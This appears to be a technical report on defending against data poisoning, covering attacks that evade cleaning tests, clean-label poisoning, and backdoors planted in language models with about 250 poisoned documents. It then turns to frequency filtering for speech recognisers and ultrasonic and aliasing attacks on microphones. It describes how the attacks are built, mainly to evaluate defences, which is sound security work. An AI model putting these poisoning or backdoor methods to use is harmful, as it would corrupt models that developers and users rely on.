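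Adding only 3% poison hardly moves the class centres, so clustering the poisoned samples doesn't get them past the distance and slab rules. To pass these rules, the attacker searches for the most harmful samples within the thresholds.

Koh and colleagues prove that if an attack using spread-out poisoned samples can produce a certain two-class support vector machine, an attack using copies of only two distinct samples, one per class, can produce the same model with no more poison in total. Deleting exact duplicates is a weak defense because the attacker can add slight random variation that makes the copies differ but keeps them close together. A search for near-copies would have a better chance of catching them.

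The three attacks differ in how they find harmful samples:

- The influence attack adjusts the samples in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the test error.
- The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts by choosing a bad model and then solves for samples that lead training to it.
- The min-max attack repeatedly adds a sample that the current model gets badly wrong but that a chosen bad model would fit well, so the sample's loss is low by the end of training.

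| Attack, with 3% poison | Error on Enron spam emails | Error on IMDB film reviews | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

With an Enron training set of 4,137 emails, about 124 poisoned emails were enough to make an otherwise accurate spam filter misclassify nearly a quarter of its test emails. The influence attack did less damage on the image tasks. It raised the error from 1% to 8% on dogs and fish and had no appreciable effect on handwritten 1s and 7s, which fits the certificates that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for the same data. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text tasks are easier to attack because they have more features and less clearly separated classes, but they leave the question open.

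These results are for linear models and, like the 2017 certificate, may not carry over to neural networks, where poison that works on one training run may fail on the next. The poisoned emails were also only word counts, which need not correspond to any readable sentence, and a person checking a few of them might well have noticed something wrong. When the attacker was wrong about the developer's training algorithm or loss function, the loss test prevented much of the damage, but the other four tests did no better than before.

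### What the same tests do stop

Attacks that ignored cleaning did much worse. The usual gradient-based attack, adjusted only to stay within the distance and slab limits, could not raise the error on the Enron dataset above 10%. The attack from Steinhardt and colleagues also could not raise it above 10%, even with some of the new improvements, because the loss test removed its high-loss samples. Copying real emails, flipping their labels and adding them to the training set raised the error by only 2 percentage points, even though these samples only had to pass the distance test.

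The older attacks still raised the error to 10%, more than three times the normal rate, so Koh and colleagues slightly overstate the defences' success when they call these attacks ineffective. But cleaning did force the attacker to do considerably more work to raise the error from 10% to 24%. It also helps a lot against someone who can change labels but not content, such as a dishonest transcriber.

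Of the five tests, the distance test was essential, because without it a few samples placed extremely far away can move the model anywhere. The slab and loss tests each lowered the error by a few percentage points. The neighbour and singular value tests did nothing to weaken the attacks, so a developer who expects a planned attack shouldn't count either as extra protection.

### Poison with correct labels

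A person checking the samples in these attacks would often reject their labels. Clean-label poison avoids this problem because its labels are ones an expert would accept, so the attacker can upload the samples and wait for the developer's own staff to label them.

In a simple version, the attacker adds a trigger to samples that already belong to the target class. If many recordings of "unlock the front door" contain a faint tone, the model may learn to associate the tone with "unlock". The words match the label, so a transcript check doesn't detect the poisoning. Such a check also misses the attack by Li Xinyuan and colleagues on spoken requests.

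Subtler versions need no trigger. The attacker picks one target input, x_t, and a wrong label for it, y_adv. Adding x_t to the training set with that label would probably work, but a label check could catch it. The attacker instead makes slight changes δ_i to other samples, which keep their correct labels y_i, so that

∇L(x_t, y_adv) ≈ average of ∇L(x_i + δ_i, y_i).

Here L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. If the two sides match, training on the altered samples has nearly the same effect as training on the mislabelled target, which never appears in the data.

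Outlier tests can sometimes find clean-label poison. Geiping and colleagues tried them on 500 images altered so that an existing model's internal representation of them resembled that of a target. The developer retrained only the model's last layer. Without a defence, the attack always worked. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both cut its success rate to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour test left it at 75%. The researchers gave the tests an unrealistic advantage by supplying the exact number of poisoned images. The tests still failed on a simpler attack that stuck a small patch on 5% of the training images. Its success rate was 70% or 80% without cleaning, depending on the patch, and between 69% and 87% after either activation clustering or spectral signatures.

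A developer can combine statistical tests with listening to a sample of the recordings. Koh and colleagues built their poison to pass statistical tests, and clean-label poison is built to get past a listener, so an attacker would need poison that does both. That should be harder to make, but it isn't known to be impossible.

### How many samples survive

If an attacker inserts m poisoned samples and cleaning catches a share R of them, m(1 − R) remain. For example, if the attacker inserts 500 and cleaning catches 90%, 50 remain. For a given number to survive, the attacker has to insert 1/(1 − R) times that number.

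| Share caught (R) | Survivors out of 500 | Samples to insert for 50 to survive | Attacker's cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 50 | 1 |
| 50% | 250 | 100 | 2 |
| 90% | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| 99% | 5 | 5,000 | 100 |

The last few percentage points of a filter's removal rate matter most. Raising the rate from 90% to 99% forces an attacker to submit ten times as many poisoned samples, while raising it from 0% to 50% only doubles the number. Whether a tenfold increase is enough depends on how hard each sample is to make and submit. The increase would be a much greater obstacle for someone who must record each sample by hand, from accounts that the developer checks, than for someone with a speech synthesiser and an unmoderated upload page.

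However, R depends on the attack as well as the cleaning method. In the trial on spoken commands by Thebaud and colleagues, clustering would have given an R of about 357 for a quiet clap but practically 1 for a loud one, even though nobody had designed the loud clap to get through. An R measured on a known attack is therefore a best-case estimate of the protection against other attacks.

Poisoned samples that pass one test often pass the next as well. In Koh and colleagues' study, one tight cluster got past three of the tests. Adding a second test therefore helps less than it would if the tests' mistakes were unrelated, in which case two tests that each catch 90% would miss only 5 of the 500 samples.

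The attack's success also depends on which samples survive cleaning. When Yang and colleagues trained a model from scratch, only about 40 of the 500 poisoned images made the attack work. If cleaning removes 90% of the poisoned images at random, about 4 of these 40 remain. If it removes only ineffective images, all 40 could be among the 50 survivors, and the attack would work as well as before.

### Whether the number or the fraction matters

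Fifty poisoned samples that survive cleaning make up 0.5% of a training set of 10,000 samples and 0.005% of a set of a million. A developer can therefore dilute what cleaning missed by adding more clean data, but this only helps if the attack depends on the fraction of poisoned samples rather than their number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for choosing the amount of data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. To the data for each of these eight set-ups they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They ran each combination three times, for a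 total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output (how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

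Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned, this time so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. The success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, whatever the percentage. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Each set needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. In a formula fitted to these runs, the required number grows with log(log n), where n is the size of the set, and going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five poisoned examples.

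However, the number depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, it ranged from 20 to 90 across learning rates.

Dilution probably has little effect because clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so a million more ordinary documents give the model no evidence about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the fine-tuning runs the model stayed the same and only the data grew.

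Attacks on ordinary behaviour are different because clean data directly contradicts the poison. In the linear models that Koh and colleagues attacked, training minimises an average over all samples. Doubling both the clean and the poisoned data leaves that average and the resulting model unchanged, so only the fraction of poisoned data matters. Language models seem to behave similarly when the poison promotes an opinion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting text in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also measures poison as a rate, but it studies general damage on clean text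 and finds that sensitivity depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

More complicated backdoors may need far more poison than 250 documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a 100-billion-token dataset that was 0.1% poisoned. If that rate counts tokens, that is about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Even so, after all the later stages of training, the attack success rate was 20%, with 32 tries allowed per task. This was a single training run, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but the result suggests that the 250-document figure applies only to simple backdoors.

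Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and longer training on such examples almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a real developer wouldn't know what to target. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning, reports that fine-tuning on clean data only reduced the attack's success rate from 81% to 80%.

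For a backdoor in a voice assistant, it is safer to plan around the number of poisoned samples that survive cleaning. Thebaud and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned recordings among more than 85,000, though they didn't vary the size of the clean set. If an attacker needs 250 samples to survive and cleaning catches 90%, the attacker has to insert 2,500. Those samples would still make up only 0.0016% of the tokens in the data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

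### Training that tolerates some poison

Since some poison will probably get through cleaning, a developer can try to make training less sensitive to it. One way is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned sample is in only one part, so 50 poisoned samples can corrupt at most 50 models. With 101 models, the 51 clean ones form a majority if they all agree. This works whatever the poison looks like, but each model learns from less than 1% of the data, which will usually make it much worse.

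Limiting the influence of individual samples takes less computation but is less reliable. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, is a standard way to stop a model from relying too much on a few samples. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made their attacks more damaging when the developer used the distance test. A heavily regularised model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned samples, so it fits the clean ones less well. Differentially private training goes further by capping each sample's effect on the parameters and adding noise, but it greatly reduces accuracy.

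Geiping and colleagues instead train the model on poisoned images. At each step of training, their method takes a batch of images, treats some as targets, uses a short attack to poison the others, and trains on all of them with their original labels. The model gradually learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. Against gradient matching, the attack that imitates a mislabelled target, the method cut the success rate from 90% to 0%. Against the two patch attacks that defeated the outlier tests, a variant that pastes pieces of other images into the training images lowered the success rate to about 26% with almost no loss of accuracy. A variant that searched for the worst possible patch barely helped, so the defence depends on which attack is used in training.

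The researchers tested an adaptive attacker, who prepares the poison on a model trained with the same defence and settings. They also tried building the defence into the attack's search, but this made the attack weaker. Many defences are tested less than this, but the same people designed both the defence and the attacks on it. The 0% success rate comes from only 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. In another experiment, where the researchers retrained only the last layer, the defence lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased training time from 8 minutes to 40.

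### Whether randomness defeats adaptation

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, propose a faster method. Subtle poison depends on precise small changes, so they disturb every training image with two kinds of noise. One is fixed and fitted to each image, as strong as possible without changing the model's output. The other is random and changes at every pass. They compared it with other defences on Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack:

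| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Differentially private training | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| Dropping isolated samples (Yang and colleagues), mild setting | 23.9% | 89.6% |
| Dropping isolated samples, strict setting | 9.1% | 86.2% |
| Fitted and random noise (Liu and colleagues) | 21.5% | 89.8% |

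Liu and colleagues say that adaptive attacks cannot break their defence because the noise is random. If the noise moves each of p pixels up or down, there are 2^p possible patterns, too many for an attacker to prepare for. But the poison only needs to work on average, and an attacker can estimate its average effect from a modest number of random noise patterns. Earlier attacks got past random cropping and flipping of images in much the same way, as the paper mentions.

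The evidence for the claim that adaptation fails comes from one attack, which the researchers adapted themselves. When they included random noise in the attacker's preparations, the success rate against the defence rose from 21.5% to 31.1%, and with both kinds of noise it was 30.5%. They base their conclusion on these rates being within a standard deviation (8 to 9 percentage points) of one another.

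Comparing the 9.5-point rise with a standard deviation is a mistake, because a standard deviation describes how much results vary from one poisoned dataset to the next. The uncertainty of an average over 24 datasets is about five times smaller. If the published figures are standard deviations, the rise is well beyond chance and adaptation clearly helped the attacker. If they are standard errors, which already account for the 24 datasets, the experiment is too small to tell. The result doesn't show that randomness defeats an adaptive attacker in either case, though the defence still stopped more than half of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended model.

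## Choosing a frequency range for voice data and measuring what it costs

Unlike data cleaning, a frequency limit doesn't require the developer to identify poisoned recordings, but the developer has to decide which frequencies to discard. This means choosing a sampling rate, lower and upper cut-offs, the filter's steepness, and whether to filter the recording or the spectrum that the recogniser computes from it.

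The developer chooses the sampling rate first because it limits how high the upper cut-off can be. Converting CD-quality recordings to 16,000 samples per second removes a large range of frequencies that are mostly useless for recognising words, and converting them to 8,000 leaves roughly what a telephone carries. In both cases the software has to filter out the high frequencies before it discards samples, or they will appear as false lower ones. If the recogniser expects 16,000 samples per second, the developer converts the 8,000-sample recording back up, and the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz stays empty.

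A lower cut-off of 80 or 100 Hz removes rumble and the hum of mains electricity with little effect on speech. A cut-off of 300 Hz also removes the fundamental frequency of most adult voices (the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate), which is typically 100 to 250 Hz. People still hear the pitch, because a voice also contains multiples of its fundamental. But the higher cut-off degrades some vowels, such as the "ee" in "key", which has its lowest resonance at around 300 Hz.

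### How sharply a filter cuts

A cut-off is not a wall. The Butterworth filter, a common design, reduces a sound of frequency f by

A(f) = 10 log₁₀(1 + (f/fc)^(2n)) decibels,

where fc is the cut-off frequency and n is the filter's order, a whole number that sets its steepness. At the cut-off itself the loss is always 3 dB, which leaves 71% of the amplitude. Well above it, each doubling of the frequency adds about 6n dB. For a low-pass filter with a cut-off of 3,800 Hz, the formula gives these losses in decibels:

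| Order | 3,400 Hz | 4,000 Hz | 5,000 Hz | 7,600 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 36.1 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 28.6 | 72.2 |

With the sixth-order filter, a tone at 5,000 Hz keeps 19% of its amplitude, so an attacker can cancel the filter's effect by multiplying the tone's amplitude by 5.3. At 7,600 Hz the tone would need 64 times the amplitude, which is much harder to deliver. The developer can suppress the 5,000 Hz tone further by lowering the cut-off, but this soon removes parts of speech too. Reducing the tone by 40 dB requires a cut-off of about 2,320 Hz with a sixth-order filter and about 3,410 Hz with a twelfth-order one. However, steeper filters delay and smear sounds near the cut-off.

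A recogniser may still detect a tone after a filter has reduced it by 36 dB. The filter weakens any speech at that frequency equally, so the tone stands out from its surroundings as much as before. Recognisers also work with logarithms, which turn the loss into the subtraction of a constant, and a model can learn to allow for a constant. The tone disappears only when it falls below noise added after the filter. In a 16-bit recording, rounding noise is about 98 dB below the loudest possible sine wave, so a tone that starts 30 dB below that maximum and loses another 36 dB is still 32 dB above the noise. To remove the tone, the developer can use a steeper filter, convert the recording to a lower sampling rate, or discard the affected frequencies from the spectrum.

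Because the order matters this much, "low-pass at 3,800 Hz" does not fully specify a filter. *SAMPA* (2026), which describes a model that finds phrase boundaries in spoken Brazilian Portuguese, specifies fourth-order Butterworth filters from the SciPy software library, run on audio at 16,000 samples per second, and lists each cut-off. A developer should also record whether the software runs the filter once or twice, because many programs run it forwards and then backwards to cancel the delay, which doubles every figure in the table.

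### Filtering the recording or the spectrum

Alternatively, the recogniser can compute its spectrum as usual and then set the values outside the chosen range to zero. If the frequencies are 40 Hz apart, a band from 300 to 5,000 Hz keeps the values numbered 8 to 125 and zeroes the rest, so a model cannot learn from anything at 7,000 Hz.

This method doesn't cut off sharply either. A frame is short and fades at both ends, so a tone spreads into neighbouring frequencies. With the Hann window, a common fade, a tone at 5,040 Hz also appears at half its strength at 5,000 Hz, just inside the band. A tone at 7,000 Hz is too far from the band for this to matter.

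Zeroing requires access to the recogniser's internals, so a developer who rents a recogniser as an online service can only filter the recording. Some models also have no step where zeroing could be done, because they take the list of measurements directly. Where zeroing is possible, the next step takes a logarithm, which is undefined at zero. Software therefore substitutes a small constant, and the model needs to have been trained with the same one.

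### What each band costs in accuracy

Eisenhofer and colleagues zeroed values in this way and measured the effect on ordinary speech. They trained Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, on 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on 333 sentences lasting 42 minutes. For each band they trained three models from scratch and reported the best. Without a filter, the word error rate was 5.90%. The best band, 200 to 7,000 Hz, had a rate of 5.55%. Narrower bands gave these rates:

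| Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off 7,000 Hz | Upper cut-off 5,000 Hz | Upper cut-off 3,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Hz | 5.90% | 5.94% | 6.40% |
| 500 Hz | 6.50% | 6.33% | 7.09% |

Limiting the frequency range raises the word error rate only slightly. A band of 300 to 3,000 Hz, narrower than a telephone's, adds half a percentage point, or about one extra error in every 200 words. With an upper limit of 7,000 Hz, raising the lower cut-off from 300 to 500 Hz, a range that contains the lowest resonance of several vowels, adds 0.60 points. That is more than the 0.50 points added by removing everything between 3,000 and 7,000 Hz.

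Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a band-pass filter might improve recognisers in general, but the evidence for that is weak. The test sentences contain about 5,600 words, so the improvement from 5.90% to 5.55% amounts to about 20 words. The search also compared many bands on those same sentences, so the best band probably came out ahead partly by chance. *SAMPA* also chose its cut-offs on test audio, and for that reason treats its comparison of filters as exploratory. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the band on one set of recordings and measuring the loss of accuracy on another.

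The table does support the claim that a recogniser trained for the purpose can work without much of the spectrum, at least for adults reading newspaper sentences aloud. However, the band with the lowest error rate, 200 to 7,000 Hz, is a poor choice for security because it leaves an attacker 85% of the original range.

A simulation of car microphones gave similar results. Raising the lower cut-off from 100 to 350 Hz reduced computed speech quality scores, while moving the upper cut-off between 4,000 and 20,000 Hz made little difference. Neither cut-off measurably affected the word error rate of the smallest version of Whisper. But the simulation used second-order filters, which reduce an 8,000 Hz sound by only 12 dB when the cut-off is 4,000 Hz. It also used just 20 sentences, which may have been in Whisper's training data. The results are therefore weak evidence that a steep filter would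 do as little harm.

### Training with the filter or adding it later

Every model in the table above was trained and tested with the same filter. A model trained on the full frequency range has learned to use whatever is there, including faint high-frequency sound that people ignore. If a developer then adds a filter, it removes part of the model's usual input, and the model has never learned to work without that part.

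Eisenhofer and colleagues measured this mismatch with their second filter, which removes sounds too quiet for people to hear. The filter raised the error rate of an ordinary Kaldi model from 5.90% to 8.74%. A model trained on filtered recordings had an error rate of 6.50% on them, so retraining avoided nearly four-fifths of the increase. The reverse mismatch had a smaller effect, as the error rate of a model trained with both filters rose from 6.10% on fully filtered speech to 6.33% when the researchers switched off the filter for inaudible sounds.

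A model can learn to transcribe some speech even from a very narrow band. *Prosody-to-Text* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a mid-sized Whisper model was fine-tuned on speech with nothing above about 450 Hz. The model transcribed 5% of utterances perfectly, and 17% with a word error rate of 25% or less. The recordings come from a single speaker in a television show, and the model is too inaccurate to use as a speech recogniser. But few people would expect it to transcribe any whole sentences correctly, because the band excludes most of what makes consonants distinct.

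Most developers can't retrain a large speech recogniser from scratch, so they usually fine-tune an existing one. On Indian call-centre recordings at 8,000 samples per second, fine-tuning with 50 hours of transcribed calls reduced the word error rate of Nvidia's English recogniser from 29.5% to 15.2%, and of its Hindi recogniser from 44.4% to 23.3%. Some of that improvement must come from learning the accents, background noise and subject matter of the calls, which also differed from the original training data.

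### Recent models on telephone-band speech

Some recent models remain accurate on frequency-limited speech without retraining. Nvidia released a 600-million-parameter English recogniser in May 2025 and tested it on speech converted to 8,000 samples per second, passed through a standard telephone coding, and converted back. Averaged over eight test sets, the word error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. On recorded meetings it rose from 11.16% to 11.98%, and on lectures it didn't change. By comparison, adding background noise 10 dB quieter than the speech raised the average to 6.95%. The conversion removes only the frequencies above 4,000 Hz, while a telephone also cuts those below about 300 Hz, so the test doesn't measure the effect of losing those lower frequencies.

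In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, K J Pavan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a narrow frequency band separately from other effects of a telephone network on speech. They used two Hindi recognisers, one of them based on Whisper. A low-pass filter at 3,400 Hz, with conversion to 8,000 samples per second, left accuracy close to that on the original recordings. GSM coding, which second-generation mobile networks use to compress speech, consistently reduced accuracy. Pavan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to limited bandwidth, but their own filter removed nearly the same frequencies and did little harm, so the compression is the more likely cause. A defender can limit the frequency range without this compression, and so probably avoid much of the loss.

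Results for Amharic vary much more. For *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) recorded eight speakers in a studio. They then simulated a phone channel by limiting the audio to 200 to 3,500 Hz, reducing differences in loudness, and adding background noise and a 50 Hz hum.

| Recogniser | Word error rate, studio | Word error rate, simulated phone |
|---|---|---|
| Ethio-ASR-Amharic, specialised in the language | 40.57% | 49.29% |
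| OmniASR-LLM-7B, multilingual | 31.59% | 84.33% |

The model that did better on clean speech became almost unusable on the phone channel. Noise may well account for most of the rise in errors, and the missing frequencies for only part of it. When Marilign and colleagues added only room noise, every OmniASR model they tested had an error rate above 64%. Still, two recognisers can react very differently to the same processing, and their scores on clean speech don't predict which will do better after it.

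Marilign and colleagues also trained models to tolerate a range of channels. They simulated channels on 10% of the recordings, drawing at random a lower cut-off between 200 and 400 Hz and an upper one between 3,000 and 4,000 Hz for each, with harsher settings for some. Together with far more training data, this reduced the word error rate on the worst channel from 79.4% to 60.7%. More data alone helped more than the simulated channels alone. On the kind of read speech that the original model had been trained on, the error rate rose from 23.2% to 25.8%. A developer who wants to be able to change the filter later could also use random cut-offs. But if only 10% of the recordings were filtered, the rest would keep any high-frequency trigger they contained, so for security the developer should filter every recording to some extent.

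K J Pavan and colleagues tried two neural networks that recreate the high frequencies missing after filtering. The speech sounded better to people, but the recognisers made more errors, probably because the networks generate plausible sound without preserving the details that separate one speech sound from another. Simply converting the speech back to its original sampling rate did less harm. A different network did help in harder conditions, with English speech sampled only 4,000 times per second. It reduced the error rate of DeepSpeech, an older recogniser, from 90% to 14%. Unfiltered speech gave about 2%, though, so a developer who can choose a wider band is better off doing that.

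### Speakers and tasks that lose the most

An average error rate can hide large losses for particular sounds and people. Hissing consonants have much of their energy above 4,000 Hz, and in one set of measurements, children's "s" sounds peaked at about 6,800 Hz on average. Low-pass filtering at 5,000 Hz makes these consonants, especially "s", harder for people to recognise, and children struggle more than adults. In English, an "s" often marks the plural, so "turn off the lights" can become "turn off the light".

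Limiting the frequency range affects children's speech more because their shorter vocal tracts produce higher resonances. The third resonance, which helps to distinguish speech sounds, often averages above 4,000 Hz in children. Tests in 2001 found that recognition of children's speech got rapidly worse once the upper limit fell below 6,000 Hz. In a later comparison, lowering the limit from 8,000 to 4,000 Hz increased recognition errors by more than twice as much for children as for adults. Those recognisers predate today's neural networks, so the gap may be smaller now. But the Kaldi table comes from adults reading newspaper text, so it isn't enough to choose a limit for a voice assistant in a family home. The developer should measure the error rate separately for children and other groups, and judge a frequency range by the group whose error rate rises most.

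Recognising who is speaking depends more on high frequencies than recognising words does. For adults, the resonances below about 4,000 Hz identify a speaker fairly well, but adding the range from 4,000 to 6,000 Hz significantly reduces the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to make false acceptances and false rejections equally frequent. For young children, the corresponding regions are 11% to 38% higher in frequency. A telephone-band filter weakened the backdoor that Krčo and colleagues tied to one person's voice, but the same filter in a bank's voice check would remove some of the information that helps distinguish the customer from an impostor.

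Detectors of synthetic speech may lose even more. When researchers removed low frequencies from the input to RawNet3, a leading detector, its performance dropped markedly only after they had removed everything up to about 4,000 Hz for real speech and about 6,000 Hz for synthetic speech. RawNet3 evidently relies on high frequencies, which a 4,000 Hz low-pass filter would remove. The researchers didn't test that filter, and a retrained detector might learn to use lower frequencies.

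A service that needs both a filtered recogniser and a detector could give the detector an unfiltered copy of the recording, but an attacker could then tamper with the high frequencies to fool the detector. The same researchers reduced that risk by training the detector on recordings with deliberately altered high frequencies. Their final system was 29.3% more accurate than the original RawNet3 on damaged and attacked recordings, and 7.7% more accurate on clean ones. This suggests that a detector can use high frequencies without relying on them as heavily.

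### Attacks that remove sound

Frequency limits are meant to stop attacks that add something to the audio. In a spectrum-reduction attack, the attacker instead removes the weakest frequencies in each stretch of speech. People barely notice, because the strong frequencies mask the weak ones, but recognisers use both. The attacker can't choose the recogniser's output, but making it wrong is enough to get spoken abuse past an automatic moderator or keep a conversation out of a surveillance system.

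The attack worked on all five speech recognisers that its designers tested at the word level, including two from Google. It could make each one mistranscribe at least 85% of single words while leaving the words intelligible. Altered recordings still worked after passing through a mobile phone network, and a listening study with 61 participants found no significant difference in how well people understood them. The attack was less effective against Google's phone-call model than against its standard model, probably because the phone-call model had been trained on degraded speech. Training a recogniser on the attack helped only slightly and considerably reduced its accuracy on ordinary speech, so retraining is a limited remedy for missing frequencies.

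A band-pass filter does not help here because the recording contains no added sound to remove. At a 2024 security conference, Wang, Sun and Li's group instead proposed ACE, a system that puts back an estimate of what is missing.

 It works in three steps:

1. It estimates how much the attacker removed by counting the frequencies with less than 0.2% of the strongest one's magnitude.
2. It fills each gap with a weighted sum of the neighbouring frequencies, F̂(f) = Σ αᵢ A(f − i). Here A is the attacked spectrum, and linear regression on pairs of original and attacked recordings supplies the weights αᵢ.
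3. It adds faint noise at all frequencies, which roughly replaces the weak sounds without disturbing the strong ones.

In tests with DeepSpeech, the attack removed 85% of the frequency components, working through each recording one speech sound or one word at a time.

| Recordings and attack | Word error rate, untouched | Attacked | Attacked, with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, by speech sound | 21.7% | 59.7% | 31.4% |
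| TIMIT, by word | 21.7% | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| VCTK, by speech sound | 48.7% | 89.7% | 57.1% |
| VCTK, by word | 48.7% | 88.5% | 68.6% |

ACE corrected 39% to 80% of the word errors the attack added, and did worst when the attacker worked on whole words. Most of the remaining errors involved consonants, which are short and quiet and so leave little to reconstruct from. Its designers report that ACE still corrected 82.3% of the added errors when an adaptive attacker changed the share of removed components every 80 milliseconds. Both recognisers tested, DeepSpeech and the even older CMU Sphinx, made many mistakes on untouched speech, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current recogniser would lose to the attack or regain with ACE.

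## Where the filter must sit in the recording chain

A band-pass filter from 300 to 5,000 Hz removes only frequencies that are outside that range when the sound reaches the filter. Higher frequencies can move into the range earlier, either in the microphone or when software lowers the sampling rate. They then look like speech, and the filter keeps them.

Recording starts when sound bends a thin membrane in the microphone, producing a weak voltage that an amplifier strengthens about tenfold (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, *BackDoor*, 2017). An analogue filter, a circuit that works on the voltage itself, then cuts the highest frequencies. A converter measures the remaining signal, usually 44,100 or 48,000 times per second. Software called a resampler lowers that rate, for example to 16,000, and other software computes the model's input features. The frequency limits described so far all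 act after the converter, on the numbers it produces.

### How ultrasound becomes speech

In an ideal microphone, doubling the sound pressure doubles the voltage. Real microphones and amplifiers come close to this for audible sound but not for ultrasound. For an input s, the output is roughly A·s + B·s², where B is much smaller than A. The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the air. In *BackDoor*'s example, a speaker plays tones at 40,000 and 50,000 Hz, and the squared term adds tones at 10,000, 80,000, 90,000 and 100,000 Hz. The analogue filter removes everything above 24,000 Hz, which leaves a 10,000 Hz tone in the recording that nobody in the room could have heard.

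Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used the same effect to deliver spoken commands. Let m(t) be the speech and f the frequency of an ultrasonic wave, the carrier. The attacker makes the carrier's strength follow the speech:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft).

All the frequencies in this signal lie close to f, so it is inaudible. Because cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), the squared term equals

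B·s² = B(½ + m + m²/2) + B(½ + m + m²/2) cos(4πft).

The second part has frequencies around 2f, and the analogue filter removes it along with the original ultrasound. The first part consists of a constant, which carries no sound, and m + m²/2, which is the speech plus some distortion. A later low-pass filter keeps this part because it has the frequencies of ordinary speech.

To find where the conversion happens, Zhang and colleagues measured the output of two types of microphone before it reached any amplifier. They put a 2,000 Hz tone on a 20,000 Hz carrier, and the 2,000 Hz tone appeared in both outputs. A filter between the microphone and the amplifier would therefore come too late for at least some of the unwanted speech.

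The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models tested, from maximum distances of 2 to 175 cm. Only the iPhone 6 Plus failed to recognise the test command, though it could still be woken from 2 cm away. Distance limits the attack because the unwanted speech depends on the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, so halving the amplitude leaves the speech a quarter as strong. An attacker can't simply turn up the volume, because the speaker also has a squared term and starts to emit audible speech.

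Larger or better equipment gets around this. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2018), Roy, Shen and colleagues used 61 small speakers and woke an Amazon Echo half the time from 24 feet (7.3 m), though closed doors and windows stopped the attack. By January 2025, Ning, He and colleagues, in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, had a device that fits in a bag and succeeded 76% of the time at 8.85 m, averaged over five voice assistants.

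Newer phones are still vulnerable. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent ultrasound through a table to six phones, including an iPhone 13 and a Galaxy S24, and woke the phones' voice assistants with a median success rate above 89.8%. Objects on the table blocked an older airborne attack but made little difference to this one.

### How resampling creates false frequencies

The second route is a software mistake, which can happen even if the microphone has no flaw. For example, a recording at 48,000 samples per second can correctly represent a 21,000 Hz tone. To reduce the recording to 16,000 samples per second, a programmer keeps every third sample. The tone now completes 21,000/16,000 = 1.3125 cycles between one sample and the next. A whole cycle brings the tone back to the same point, so only the remaining 0.3125 of a cycle affects the samples. A 5,000 Hz tone also advances 0.3125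 of a cycle between samples, so the two tones produce the same list of numbers, an effect called aliasing.

A filter that runs afterwards can't separate the false 5,000 Hz tone from real speech at 5,000 Hz. The low-pass filter has to come first:

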